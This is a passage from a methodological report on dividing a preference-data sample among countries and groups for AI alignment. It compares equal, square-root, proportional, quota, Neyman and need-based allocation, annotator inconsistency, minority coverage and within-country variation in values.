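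The exponent reflects how much the developer cares about errors in large countries compared with small ones. Suppose the developer weights each country's squared error by its importance and wants to minimize the total. The best number of participants from each country is then proportional to the square root of its importance. Equal allocation is best if all countries are equally important, and square-root allocation is best if importance is proportional to population. Proportional allocation is best if importance is proportional to the square of population, which is how each country's squared error is weighted in the squared error of the world average.

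Nicholas Longford made this choice explicit in a 2006 method for small areas. Molefe and Clark explain in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* that the method sets each area's importance as its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. This exponent is twice the one used to allocate places, so an exponent of 1 in Longford's method corresponds to the square-root rule. The method also adds a term for the error in the overall average, and a developer can choose how much importance to give it. Molefe and Clark conclude that when both the areas and the whole matter, an allocation optimised for both works better than the equal and proportional rules.

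Molefe reports that several methods for finding the optimum sometimes give the smallest areas no participants. These methods can still produce an estimate for such an area because they use composite estimates, which blend an area's own answers with information from elsewhere. This may be acceptable for a small province that resembles its neighbours, but it is much harder to defend for a country's values, since the developer would be assuming the similarity that the sample should test. In these studies, simpler rules that give every area some participants came close to the optimum, including power allocation with a well-chosen exponent.

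Leslie Kish proposed another compromise. If a country's share of the population is W and there are H countries, its places are proportional to √(W² + 1/H²). Large countries, whose W is well above 1/H, get places nearly in proportion to their population, while small countries all get almost the same number. The formula minimises the sum of the variances of two world averages, one that counts people equally and one that counts countries equally.

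### Minimum quotas and graduated seats

A minimum quota is easier to explain than an exponent. The developer sets a minimum number of participants per country, then divides the remaining places among the countries above the minimum in proportion to population. With a minimum of 100 in the four-country world, C and D get 100 each, and A and B share the other 1,800 places in a ratio of ten to one.

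| Rule | A | B | C | D | Effective world sample | Widest national margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, q = ¼ | 970 | 546 | 307 | 177 | 1,180 | 7.4 points |
| Power, q = ¾ | 1,645 | 293 | 52 | 10 | 1,920 | 31 points |
| Kish's compromise | 1,099 | 313 | 294 | 294 | 1,310 | 5.7 points |
| Minimum of 100 | 1,636 | 164 | 100 | 100 | 1,830 | 9.8 points |

The minimum of 100 does better than the square-root rule for D and for the world average. It does worse for C and much worse for B, whose margin is 7.7 points instead of 4.7. If a developer knows the widest national margin it will accept, a minimum quota is the most efficient way to stay within it, again assuming that opinion is equally divided everywhere. The quota gives small countries just enough people to meet that limit and uses the rest to make the world average more precise. A power rule makes more sense if extra precision in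 middle-sized countries is still useful beyond that limit.

Minimum quotas require a large sample when there are many countries. A minimum of 100 participants in each of 190 countries requires 19,000 participants before any country gets extra places for its population. With 1,000 participants, the minimum could be no higher than five. A developer with a small budget therefore has to choose which countries to leave out or combine.

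The European Parliament gives each member state between 6 and 96 seats. On the figures used by Germany's constitutional court, Germany has about 205 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats. A square-root rule would give it about 14 times as many, so the parliament is close to square-root allocation for these two countries. However, member states negotiated the limits, and the countries in between need not follow the same rule.

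Fishkin's forum drew its 362 participants from the 27 member states of the time, in proportion to each state's seats in the parliament. Every country was represented, which mattered because one of the subjects was which decisions to leave to national governments. Fishkin describes the link to parliamentary seats as a modest political compromise. An average of 13 people per country was too few to measure opinion in most countries, but the organizers could still check how representative the 362 participants were by comparing them with a larger group of 3,500.

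### Choosing the exponent

The case for q = ½ is easiest to see for a user whose model adapts to their country. Suppose one of the billion people in the four-country world is chosen at random. The likely error in the estimate for that person's country can be measured by averaging the squared margins over all people and taking the square root. This gives 4.4 points for both equal and proportional allocation, which would match each other with any number of countries and any populations. Square-root allocation gives 3.0 points, the lowest possible.

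This justifies the square root for a developer who wants national estimates and weights each error by the number of people it affects, but not for one who needs only a world average or owes every country the same precision. A developer with several of these aims can choose an exponent in between, but should say how important each aim is instead of presenting ½ as a neutral midpoint.

Hadfield offers another derivation, using a second index that compares a sample with square-root shares. The paper states, without proof, that these shares minimise the largest relative error among groups if variation within a group grows with its size. But if variation grew in proportion to population, making all national margins of error equal would require proportional allocation. Also, variation in answers to a yes-or-no question is greatest when opinion splits evenly, whatever the country's population. A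 better argument concerns how much a model learns from each extra participant, but it belongs with need-based allocation.

Hadfield's index is still useful for checking whether a sample follows the square-root rule. The fifth round of Global Dialogues scored 0.59 against national population shares and 0.51 against square-root shares, so its large deviations from population shares were not simply the result of a square-root design.

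The best exponent also depends on how many people the developer can recruit. *Sample allocation balancing overall representativeness and stratum precision* (2018) compared equal, logarithmic, cube-root, square-root and proportional allocation by how unevenly each spread selection chances and sampling errors. Equal allocation was the most efficient with small samples. As the total grew, the best rule became the logarithm, then the cube root, then the square root, and finally proportional allocation. The main weakness of proportional allocation shrinks as the sample grows. With a million participants in the four-country world, D would get 1,000 people and need no special treatment. But for a developer who wanted only a world average, proportional allocation would be best at any size.

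None of these arguments from precision settles who should have authority over a model. The British scientist Lionel Penrose made a political argument for square roots in 1946, but it concerns assemblies where each country votes as a block. If people vote independently and at random, the chance that one person's vote decides a national ballot is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Giving countries block votes in proportion to that square root therefore gives all citizens about the same influence. Participants in a preference dataset don't vote in national blocks, so the argument doesn't apply to them. If a developer counts every answer once, the square-root rule gives a resident of D 30 times as much expected influence as a resident of A. Weighting the answers by population removes that advantage but leaves the precision of 1,650 participants instead of 2,000.

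## More people where the need is greater

Equal, proportional and square-root allocation use only a list of countries and their populations. Need-based allocation requires more information, because the developer recruits more participants where people disagree more, where the model performs worse, where little data exists, or where bad answers do more harm. These four kinds of need can be greatest in different countries, so a developer who promises to recruit "where the need is greatest" still has to choose which kind of need to use.

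### Four kinds of need

A developer can measure disagreement by asking many people in each country the same questions. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta gave its annotators a fixed set of prompts for this purpose, and the annotators also wrote their own. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of tests of model behaviour in different cultures, reports how far raters agreed within each of 12 cultures. It required only five raters per culture, so its figures are too imprecise to use for dividing a sample.

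To measure performance, the developer can hold back some comparisons from each country and count how often the reward model scores the answer that people there rejected higher than the one they chose. Part of this error is unavoidable. If 80% of people in a country prefer a blunt answer, a model that gives each answer one score will be wrong about at least 20% of them. If the error rate there is 30%, better data can remove at most 10 percentage points of it, compared with 25 in a country where 95% agree and the error rate is the same. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) offers a ready-made test, but its checkers agreed only 72% of the time on whether the preferred answers were culturally appropriate, so a low score can reflect unreliable labels in the test.

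The easiest measure of need is how much data already exists for each group. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, cite an extreme case from genetics, where 78% of the people in studies linking genes to disease had European ancestry and 2% had African ancestry. Such counts don't show whether a model does badly without more data from the underrepresented groups, since data from similar groups may be enough.

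Exposure to harm depends on how likely a bad answer is, how many people it would reach and how much damage it would do. Usage records and tests can help estimate the likelihood and the number of people, but the damage is a matter of judgement, preferably with advice from the people at risk. In practice, someone sets a priority weight for each group before data collection starts.

### Disagreement and Neyman allocation

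In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for sampling more people where answers vary more. A country's number of participants, n, should be proportional to w × S, where w is its share of the world population and S is the standard deviation of its answers. The rule gives the most precise world average for a fixed total number of participants.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) works out how many participants each country should have by adding them one at a time. Suppose a country has weight w in the world average, n participants, and a standard deviation of S among its people's answers. It contributes w²S²/n to the variance of the world average, and one more participant there reduces this by w²S²/(n(n + 1)). The developer should always add the next participant where this reduction is largest. This keeps the reductions roughly equal across countries, so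 n ends up roughly proportional to wS.

For a yes-or-no question, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. It is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and 0.3 when 90% agree. Suppose 90% of people in A agree and the other three countries split evenly. Neyman allocation then gives A 1,688 of the 2,000 places, B 281, C 28 and D 3, compared with 1,800, 180, 18 and 2 under proportional allocation. This lowers the variance of the world average by only 3.4%. D is still almost absent because disagreement within D counts only through its effect on the world average, which is small.

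A developer who wants the same margin of error in every country should make n proportional to S² and ignore population. A would then get 214 places and each of the other countries 595. The standard deviation S also changes with the question. People in A may agree about blunt answers but split evenly on religion, so a survey with many topics needs an average of S across them. This average will differ less between countries than S does on any one question.

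Neyman allocation can help more when the strata differ more. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped test questions by a smaller model's uncertainty, then compared five rules for choosing which questions to have labelled. An approximate Neyman rule beat equal, proportional and square-root allocation at nearly all budgets. Its average squared error was about 84% of simple random sampling's, so simple random sampling would need roughly a fifth more labels to match it.

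### When carelessness looks like disagreement

Neyman's formula can't distinguish differences of opinion from careless answers. Suppose 90% of people in a country agree, but 30% of the annotators there answer at random. The data will show 78% agreement, S will rise from 0.3 to 0.41, and the country's weight in the allocation will grow by 38%. Adding participants would make the 78% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true 90%.

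Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unstable answers in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. In 20% of the 683 cases they found where a PRISM annotator had scored nearly the same prompt and answer twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, an annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

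The researchers distinguish several causes of inconsistent answers. Some people have no opinion but answer anyway. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on what the wording brings to mind. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced to someone one day and evasive to the same person the next. Of 44 cases where a PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, the researchers attributed 57% to missing opinions and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe PRISM as a whole.

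In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so such raters may account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing people at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

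A developer can account for unstable answers cheaply by asking each participant a few questions twice, in different words and some time apart. The gap between a person's two answers gives an estimate of instability, which the developer can subtract from the total variation before calculating quotas. If a country's answers are unusually unstable, improving its questionnaire will probably help more than recruiting more people. Screening participants by background won't work, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Repeated questions also don't show when people consistently interpret the same word differently from one another. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting, and interviews are better for finding such differences.

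### What a model learns from each extra person

A developer who trains a model usually cares less about average opinion than about how often the model gives people bad answers. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) studies how to divide training data among groups to reduce such errors. In the simplest version of its model, the error for a group is s²/n, where n is the number of participants from the group and s² measures how hard the group is to learn about.

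The error across the whole population is the sum of w × s²/n over all groups. One more participant from a group lowers that group's error by about s²/n², and the population-wide error by ws²/n². As with Neyman allocation, the best division makes this gain the same everywhere, so n² must be proportional to ws², and

n is proportional to s × √w.

If all groups are equally hard to learn about, this is square-root allocation, derived here from how a model learns instead of from the precision of national estimates.

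Neyman's formula uses population share, w, while this one uses √w, because an overestimate for one country can cancel an underestimate for another in a world average, but a good answer in A doesn't make up for a bad one in D.

Suppose that D is harder to learn about and its s² is four times that of the other countries. Its s is then twice as large, so its quota rises from 46 to about 90. The other countries' quotas fall by a total of 44.

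If the goal is to help the worst-served group, the developer should instead make s²/n equal across groups. As long as one group has a larger error than the rest, moving participants to it lowers the largest error. Each group's quota is then proportional to its s², regardless of its population, so D gets about 1,143 participants and A, B and C get about 286 each.

The table sets s² at 1,000 for A, B and C and 4,000 for D. The average counts every person in the world equally.

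| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Average error | Error for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root, ignoring D's difficulty | 1,380 | 436 | 138 | 46 | 1.01 | 87 |
| Smallest average error | 1,349 | 426 | 135 | 90 | 0.99 | 44 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2.01 | 8 |
| Smallest worst error | 286 | 286 | 286 | 1,143 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Adding 44 people from D halves the error there and hardly affects the average error. Equal allocation lowers D's error much further, to 8, but doubles the average. Moving from equal allocation to the allocation that minimizes the largest error raises the error from 2 to 3.5 for 999 million people and lowers it from 8 to 3.5 for one million. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off would accept this. Others may think equal allocation already does enough for D.

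Always sampling from the worst-served group can do little to help that group. Cai and colleagues simulated genetic risk scores for people of European and African descent, with settings that happened to make the scores worse for Europeans at every sample size. A rule that always sampled the worse-served group therefore collected all its new data from Europeans. Additional European data had almost stopped helping, so the rule left scores for the African group much less accurate than they could have been, with practically no gain for Europeans. The simulation isn't evidence about real genetics, but it shows that a developer needs to know how fast a group's error falls with more data, as well as how large the error is.

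### How well the learning curve fits

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues tested their model on five datasets, each with two groups: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with more and less education, and incomes of women and men. None of the datasets involved preferences or countries, and the models trained on them were small by today's standards.

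They kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied each group's share from 0 to 100%. Over a wide middle range of shares, the population-wide error often barely changed, while the errors of the two groups changed considerably. For the photographs, the population-wide error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. A developer can therefore often help a small group without raising the average error much, as in the example with D.

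But the fitted curves were much flatter than s²/n. The full model has a term that falls as 1/n^p, another that depends on everybody's data, and a constant that more data does not reduce. With this curve, the best n is proportional to (ws²)^(1/(p + 1)), which gives the square root of w only when p = 1. The fitted values of p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. If all four countries are equally hard to learn about, D's quota falls from 46 to 17 when p is 0.5, and to 6 when p is 0.2. The less the model learns from each additional person, the closer the best allocation for the average is to the proportional rule.

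These estimates were unstable, and p often differed between the two groups, although the formula assumes it is the same for both. They are good evidence that the square root isn't a law of machine learning, but too weak to support any particular exponent for preference data.

### When extra data makes no difference

Sometimes more data from a group doesn't help that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained models on four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and potentially toxic online comments. They split each dataset in two by attributes such as age, sex or type of image. For each split, they created training sets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used each set to retrain the last layer of a model that had already learned the task.

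In the three real-world datasets, training only on a group's data instead of on none of it raised accuracy for that group by between 0 and about 14 percentage points, according to the fitted slopes. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether this stage of training used only their data or none of it. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the training data didn't include that source.

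Groups that were rare in the earlier training data, or that the model served badly at the start, didn't consistently gain more from extra data. A better predictor of these differences was the distance between groups in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts each input. The researchers measured this distance between inputs with the same correct label. If the model represents harmless comments from two groups similarly, and does the same for toxic ones, then what it learns from one group carries over to the other.

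They measured this separation on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the digit experiment, they coloured the digits red or green and had the model classify each as odd or even. Red and green digits were barely separated inside the model, and the colour mix of the training data made little difference. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply when that group was missing from the training data. The pattern also appeared in two large medical models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by type of X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

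A developer of preference data should find out whether a country's participants teach the model something that other participants don't. But the tests covered tasks with two possible labels, and the digits, X-rays and skin images had correct answers that didn't depend on who was asked. People in two countries can read the same reply and want different things. The developer can't detect this from the text alone, because measuring separation among inputs with the same label requires labels from both countries. Alloula and colleagues also warn that others could misuse their finding to avoid paying for data from marginalised groups.

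*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds a similar distinction into the reward model. The model learns features that all groups share from everyone's comparisons, and learns how much weight each group gives them from that group's own data. If people in A and D both dislike rambling answers, the model can learn that from A's participants, but it can learn how much D's people value deference to elders only from D's participants.

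### A pilot first, then the rest of the budget

A developer seldom knows S, s or the learning curve in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that nobody can apply the ideal Neyman quotas directly, because calculating them requires labels the developer has not yet collected. The usual solution is adaptive collection, in which early results determine where to recruit next.

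*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a simple two-step version in which every stratum first gets the same small sample, and the remaining places are then divided according to the estimated standard deviations. In the four-country world, a developer could start with 100 people from each country, which leaves 1,600 places. It would train a model on some of these people and test it on the others. If the pilot suggests that D's s² is four times that of each other country, minimizing the average error requires 90 people from D. D already has 100, so the remaining places go to A, B and C. Minimizing the worst error instead gives D about 1,043 more people and each of the others about 186.

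The pilot must be large enough to support these decisions. With 100 people from each of two countries, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of almost 14 points, so a pilot can miss a real gap or show one that doesn't exist. If 80% of D's residents hold one view and the pilot samples only five residents, all five will agree about a third of the time. The estimated S is then 0, and a naive rule will assign no more participants to D.

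Morikawa and colleagues found that rules that rely on a tiny pilot can have errors more than ten times those of the ideal allocation. Their alternative tracks the uncertainty in each S. Before choosing each new participant, it draws a plausible value of S for every stratum and recruits from the stratum where that value implies the greatest gain. A stratum with few participants sometimes gets a high value, so the rule keeps recruiting from it. In a test on online comments, the squared error stayed within about 8% of the ideal and was 7–14% lower than with equal allocation. The method can also account for differences in cost per participant.

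*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) replaces the pilot with an AI judge's predictions of where people will disagree. The gains depended on the judge and the dataset. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate differences between societies, so using this method to divide a sample among countries is risky.

Rolf and colleagues tried adaptive collection with book reviews. They fitted learning curves to a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used the curves to choose each genre's share of a new training set, aiming to minimise error for the genre with the higher error. On average, these shares did better than equal or proportional ones. But across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000. A developer should therefore collect in several rounds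 and re-estimate after each, instead of projecting far beyond the pilot.

### Recent work on preference budgets

Alignment research has only recently begun to treat the choice of people as part of the design. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select annotators and conversations together, so that the reward model learns as much as possible from each comparison. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a need-based rule for preference data. In its setup, a developer can afford human labels for 20% of the comparisons and uses a model's predictions for the rest.

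For each comparison, the method multiplies three quantities: the error that a human label would probably remove, the person's priority weight, and a factor that grows when the current data represent that person poorly. It selects the comparison with the highest product, updates the person's score and repeats. One setting raises the weight of a chosen group, and the other controls how strongly the method favours poorly represented people.

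The experiments used invented people from several world regions and machine-generated preferences instead of human labels. Doubling the weight of a group with 10% of the people gave it more than a third of the budget. The accuracy score for its labels rose by 9 to 10 points, but the average score and the score of the worst-represented tenth fell. Also favouring badly represented people reduced these losses. Models trained with both adjustments gained 75–86% of the average improvement that labelling everything would have brought.

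After training, though, the choice of priorities made little difference. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared four priority settings, each score varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings for people in the training data, while the method's choice of informative comparisons beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. One likely reason is that the priority group was a random tenth of the invented people, so the model could learn much of what they wanted from everybody else. A real minority with distinctive views might gain more from priority, but the experiment didn't test this.

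*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for selecting both survey questions and respondents. In each round, the method groups similar people, selects the most typical member of each group to answer, and predicts everyone else's answers. On the CES, an American election survey, it improved predictions by more than 12% in relative terms when 10% of the people could be asked. The method needs answers from fewer people because it assumes that similar people think alike, so a person who disagrees with apparently similar people is less likely to be asked and more likely to have their answers predicted wrongly.

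Equal amounts of data don't guarantee that a model will serve groups equally well. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapted four models to 13 demographic groups with matched budgets, and some groups gained more than others. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a limit on how badly a model can serve each of many overlapping groups, such as women, Muslims and rural people. The statistical error in each group's guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of its expected number of participants. The number of groups matters much less than the size of the smallest, which is another reason to sample small groups separately.

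### Who defines need, and can they measure it?

Whoever defines need gains power over the sample. A company could define it as error among paying customers and give most of the sample to rich countries, or choose a test on which its favoured markets do badly. Population figures are much harder to manipulate. Cai and colleagues reply that every allocation implies priorities, including equal and proportional ones, and that stating them lets others object. They also propose an audit in which an outsider states their own priorities, calculates the best result the same budget could have achieved by those priorities, and compares it with the actual result. The audit works only if the company publishes its costs and errors by group. The company should also define need before it sees the pilot results, or it can pick the definition that gives the quotas it wanted.

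A developer doesn't make its priorities legitimate by stating them. If annotators are to have authority over a model, giving a group more votes because the model predicts its views badly treats a technical problem as a political claim. The developer can use need to decide how many people to ask in each group, and then weight their answers by a different principle.

Another objection is that need is hardest to measure where data are missing, since developers can't measure a model's error for a country without test data. Using other models in place of the missing data doesn't solve this. *Who Should We Listen to More?* estimates error by comparing one model's guesses with those of several others. If every model is 95% sure that Nigerians prefer a certain answer, the estimated error is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 5% of Nigerians in fact prefer it, the true error is about 0.86,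 but the method would give Nigerians low priority. The best reply is to set a minimum quota for every country before estimating need. This makes sampling somewhat less efficient, but without it a mistaken estimate can exclude a country for good.

Quotas may also become outdated when the model changes. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) found that training data chosen to suit one model could work worse for a different kind of model than randomly chosen data. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that datasets often outlast the models that helped to select them. In Alloula and colleagues' results, the large medical models separated patients by age and gender more than the smaller X-ray model did, so a group's data might make a difference to one model even if it made none to the previous one.

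The problem is probably smaller for national quotas than for these methods, which pick individual examples. Successive language models are also more alike than the models in the 2018 experiments. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that selected data generally transfer reasonably well, but not always, between models with the transformer design, which nearly all large language models use. A developer can limit the risk by using a fixed rule for most of the sample and adjusting only the rest to the current model's errors. For example, if 1,200 of the 2,000 places follow square-root allocation, the next model's sample still includes 828 people from A and 28 from D whom the developer recruited without regard to the previous model's errors.

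## What each rule does to minorities

The allocation rules fix how many participants each country gets, but not which residents are chosen. Whether a small group appears in the sample depends on the rule and on where the group's members live. Icelanders are few, but they have their own country and therefore their own places in the sample. India's Muslims share India's places with a much larger majority. The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and are a minority in all four.

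### Three kinds of minority

Suppose 45 million people in A, 5% of its population, belong to a religious minority, and another group has 18 million members in A and 9 million in B. The table shows how many of the 2,000 participants would come from each group on average if the developer drew people at random within every country.

| Group | Members | Equal | Square-root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
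| Residents of D | 1 million | 500 | 46 | 2 |
| Minority inside A | 45 million | 25 | 69 | 90 |
| Group spread over A and B | 27 million | 60 | 71 | 54 |

The minority inside A has 45 times as many people as D, but equal allocation gives it a twentieth as many participants. Its margin of error is then almost 20 points, compared with 4.4 for D. Proportional allocation gives the minority 90 participants and a margin of about 10 points, but leaves D with only two participants.

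The square-root rule gives the most places to the group spread over A and B, because it samples A much more heavily than the equal rule and B more heavily than the proportional rule. But 44 of the group's 71 participants come from B, where a third of the group's members live. If the developer weights the answers to match where the members live, the effective sample size is about 54, the same as under the proportional rule. Under the equal rule, it is about 21.

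The results differ for another cross-border group, with 900,000 members in C and 100,000 in D, which gets 100 participants under equal allocation, 18 under the square-root rule and 2 under the proportional rule. A developer therefore needs to know where such groups live to tell which rule suits them.

The differences are just as large with real populations. *PLURAL* uses 100 respondents each from India and Iceland. India's 2011 census counted about 14% of the population as Muslim. If the Indian respondents match that share, 14 respondents represent about 200 million Muslims, while 100 represent about 400,000 Icelanders.

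### How often a small group is missed

The table gives averages, and a particular sample can contain more or fewer people from a group. If a group makes up a share p of a country, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A national sample of 100 therefore misses a 2% minority about 13% of the time and a 1% minority about 37% of the time. If a developer sampled 100 people in each of 20 countries that each had a 1% minority, about seven of those minorities would have nobody in the data. Matching the sample by sex, age and education, as *PLURAL* does, helps only if the minority differs from the majority in those respects.

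A sample needs about 3/p people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a minority, where p is the minority's share of the population. That is 150 people for a 2% minority and 300 for a 1% minority. Estimating the group's opinions takes far more. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, divided the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and used a group's answers to a question only if at least 30 members had answered it. Three ethnic and seven religious categories make 21 possible combinations, but only eight were large enough. Some of the others are probably rare in Singapore itself, but even a group with 1% of the population would have only about 20 people in a survey of this size. A group of 30 still has a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

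A minority can also be missing from individual items, since most annotators judge only a small part of a dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, which is an unusually large number of people per prompt. Even so, if ten people were chosen at random for each prompt, 60% of the prompts would have nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

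*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating real disagreement from careless answers. Its simulation randomly assigned between 3 and 15 annotators to each item and varied the minority's share of annotators from 10% to 50%. The method needed more annotations per item to recover the opinions of smaller minorities. With a 10% minority and three annotators per item, 73% of items would have no minority annotator. Even with 15 annotators per item, 21% would have none.

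Even when minority annotators judge an item, a majority vote can discard their view. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the rules that different demographic groups seemed to follow when judging whether content was safe. Most groups' rules marked some items as unsafe that the majority had labelled safe.

### How much values vary within countries

A developer with money for more participants can add countries or add people in the countries it already covers. The choice depends partly on how much people's values differ within countries compared with between them. Researchers usually express this as the share of variance that lies between countries, which would be 100% if everyone within each country agreed but countries differed.

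The real share seems to be much lower. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which covers four kinds of values, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Differences between countries made up 16–21% of the variance, and differences within countries made up the rest. If a fifth of the variance lies between countries, two people from different countries typically differ only about 12% more than two people from the same country.

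These percentages are rough. Each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging hides the differences between people in the same sample. The share of variation between countries is probably lower among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variance in survey answers. But individual answers contain mistakes and careless responses, which count as variation within countries and make the within-country share look larger than it is.

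Taras and colleagues also treated all Arab countries as one unit and all African countries except South Africa as another, so any differences among the countries in a unit counted as variation within it. The respondents averaged 29 years of age and 14 years of education, and young, educated people may resemble one another across borders more than older or less educated people do.

The same data suggest that the usual quotas capture differences within countries poorly. Most samples match the population by age and sex, but both were weak predictors of values in the studies. Occupation was a much better predictor, with just seven categories accounting for about half the variance in the acceptance of unequal power. However, country better predicted how much people value competition and success over care and solidarity, explaining 18.5% of the variance, compared with 12.8% for occupation.

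In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They analysed three surveys, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring a shared national culture. Similarly, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that most of the examples people gave of a value in practice varied more within countries than between them.

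Some groups within a country differ in their values about as much as whole countries do. Researchers can measure this with F_ST, a statistic from genetics that gives the share of total variation that is between groups. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites an analysis of the World Values Survey that compared the United States and China with other countries. F_ST ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and reached 0.12 between groups within a country. A sample that covers two countries can therefore miss a difference of similar size inside one of them.

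### A European study of people and models

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) gives country a larger role, but it measures something different. The researchers compared ten language models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every survey question 20 times and took its most common answer. They then scored each respondent from 0 to 1 on how close that person's answers were to each model's.

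The researchers tried to predict these scores from people's country, from 15 social characteristics such as education, income and religion, and from both together. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance, depending on the model, which was at least on par with all 15 characteristics combined. The gaps between countries barely changed when the researchers weighted every country to have a similar social mix, so differences in the make-up of national populations weren't the reason for them.

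Country and social characteristics together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation. A developer could set quotas for all 15 characteristics in every country and still miss much of why some people agree with a model more than others do.

These figures measure people's agreement with models, so they only indirectly show how much people's values differ. Two people with opposite opinions get the same score if the model's answer lies halfway between theirs. For most models, country explained much less of the variance on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as the importance of being rich or helping others, than on the full set, which also covered topics such as climate change and gay rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers on those topics may mainly reflect a country's politics and media.

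Muslims had the lowest average agreement with the models of any social group, 0.035 below the overall mean. People who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below the mean. Among countries, agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria. The gap between them was 0.09, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic.

Muslims in Europe are another group spread over many countries. By pooling 30 national samples, the researchers could estimate Muslims' average agreement. In the results by country, they left out every group with fewer than 30 respondents there. Pooling solves the small-sample problem, but the average may describe neither Bulgarian nor French Muslims well if the two differ on the questions.

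### More countries or more people

Studying a few countries in depth is usually a mistake when estimating an average over many countries, even if four-fifths of the variation lies within countries. People from one country form a cluster, just as one annotator's comparisons do, so the same correction applies. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by 1 + (b − 1) × roh, where b is the number of people per country and roh is the share of variance between countries.

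Suppose a developer samples 2,000 people from randomly chosen countries of equal population, and 20% of the variance in their answers lies between countries (roh = 0.2). With 100 people from each of 20 countries, the effective sample size is about 96. With 20 people from each of 100 countries, it is about 417. Even if only 5% of the variance lies between countries, moving from 20 countries to 100 raises the effective sample size from about 336 to 1,026.

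A sample of 20 people per country includes, on average, only one member of a 5% minority. A developer who wants to learn about minorities needs to sample several hundred people in a country or recruit members of the minority directly. Sampling more countries improves the average and helps small nations, while sampling more people within a country helps its minorities. A reasonable compromise is a modest sample in many countries and a much larger one in countries whose minorities are large or have reason to want different things from a model.

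Variation within countries also limits how much a model gains from knowing where a user lives. If a fifth of the variance in values lies between countries, a model that adapts only to nationality can account for at most that fifth. *PLURAL* warns that a model aimed at the statistical centre of a user's country risks stereotyping that user, although ignoring national tendencies would erase real differences.

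### PRISM's welfare experiment

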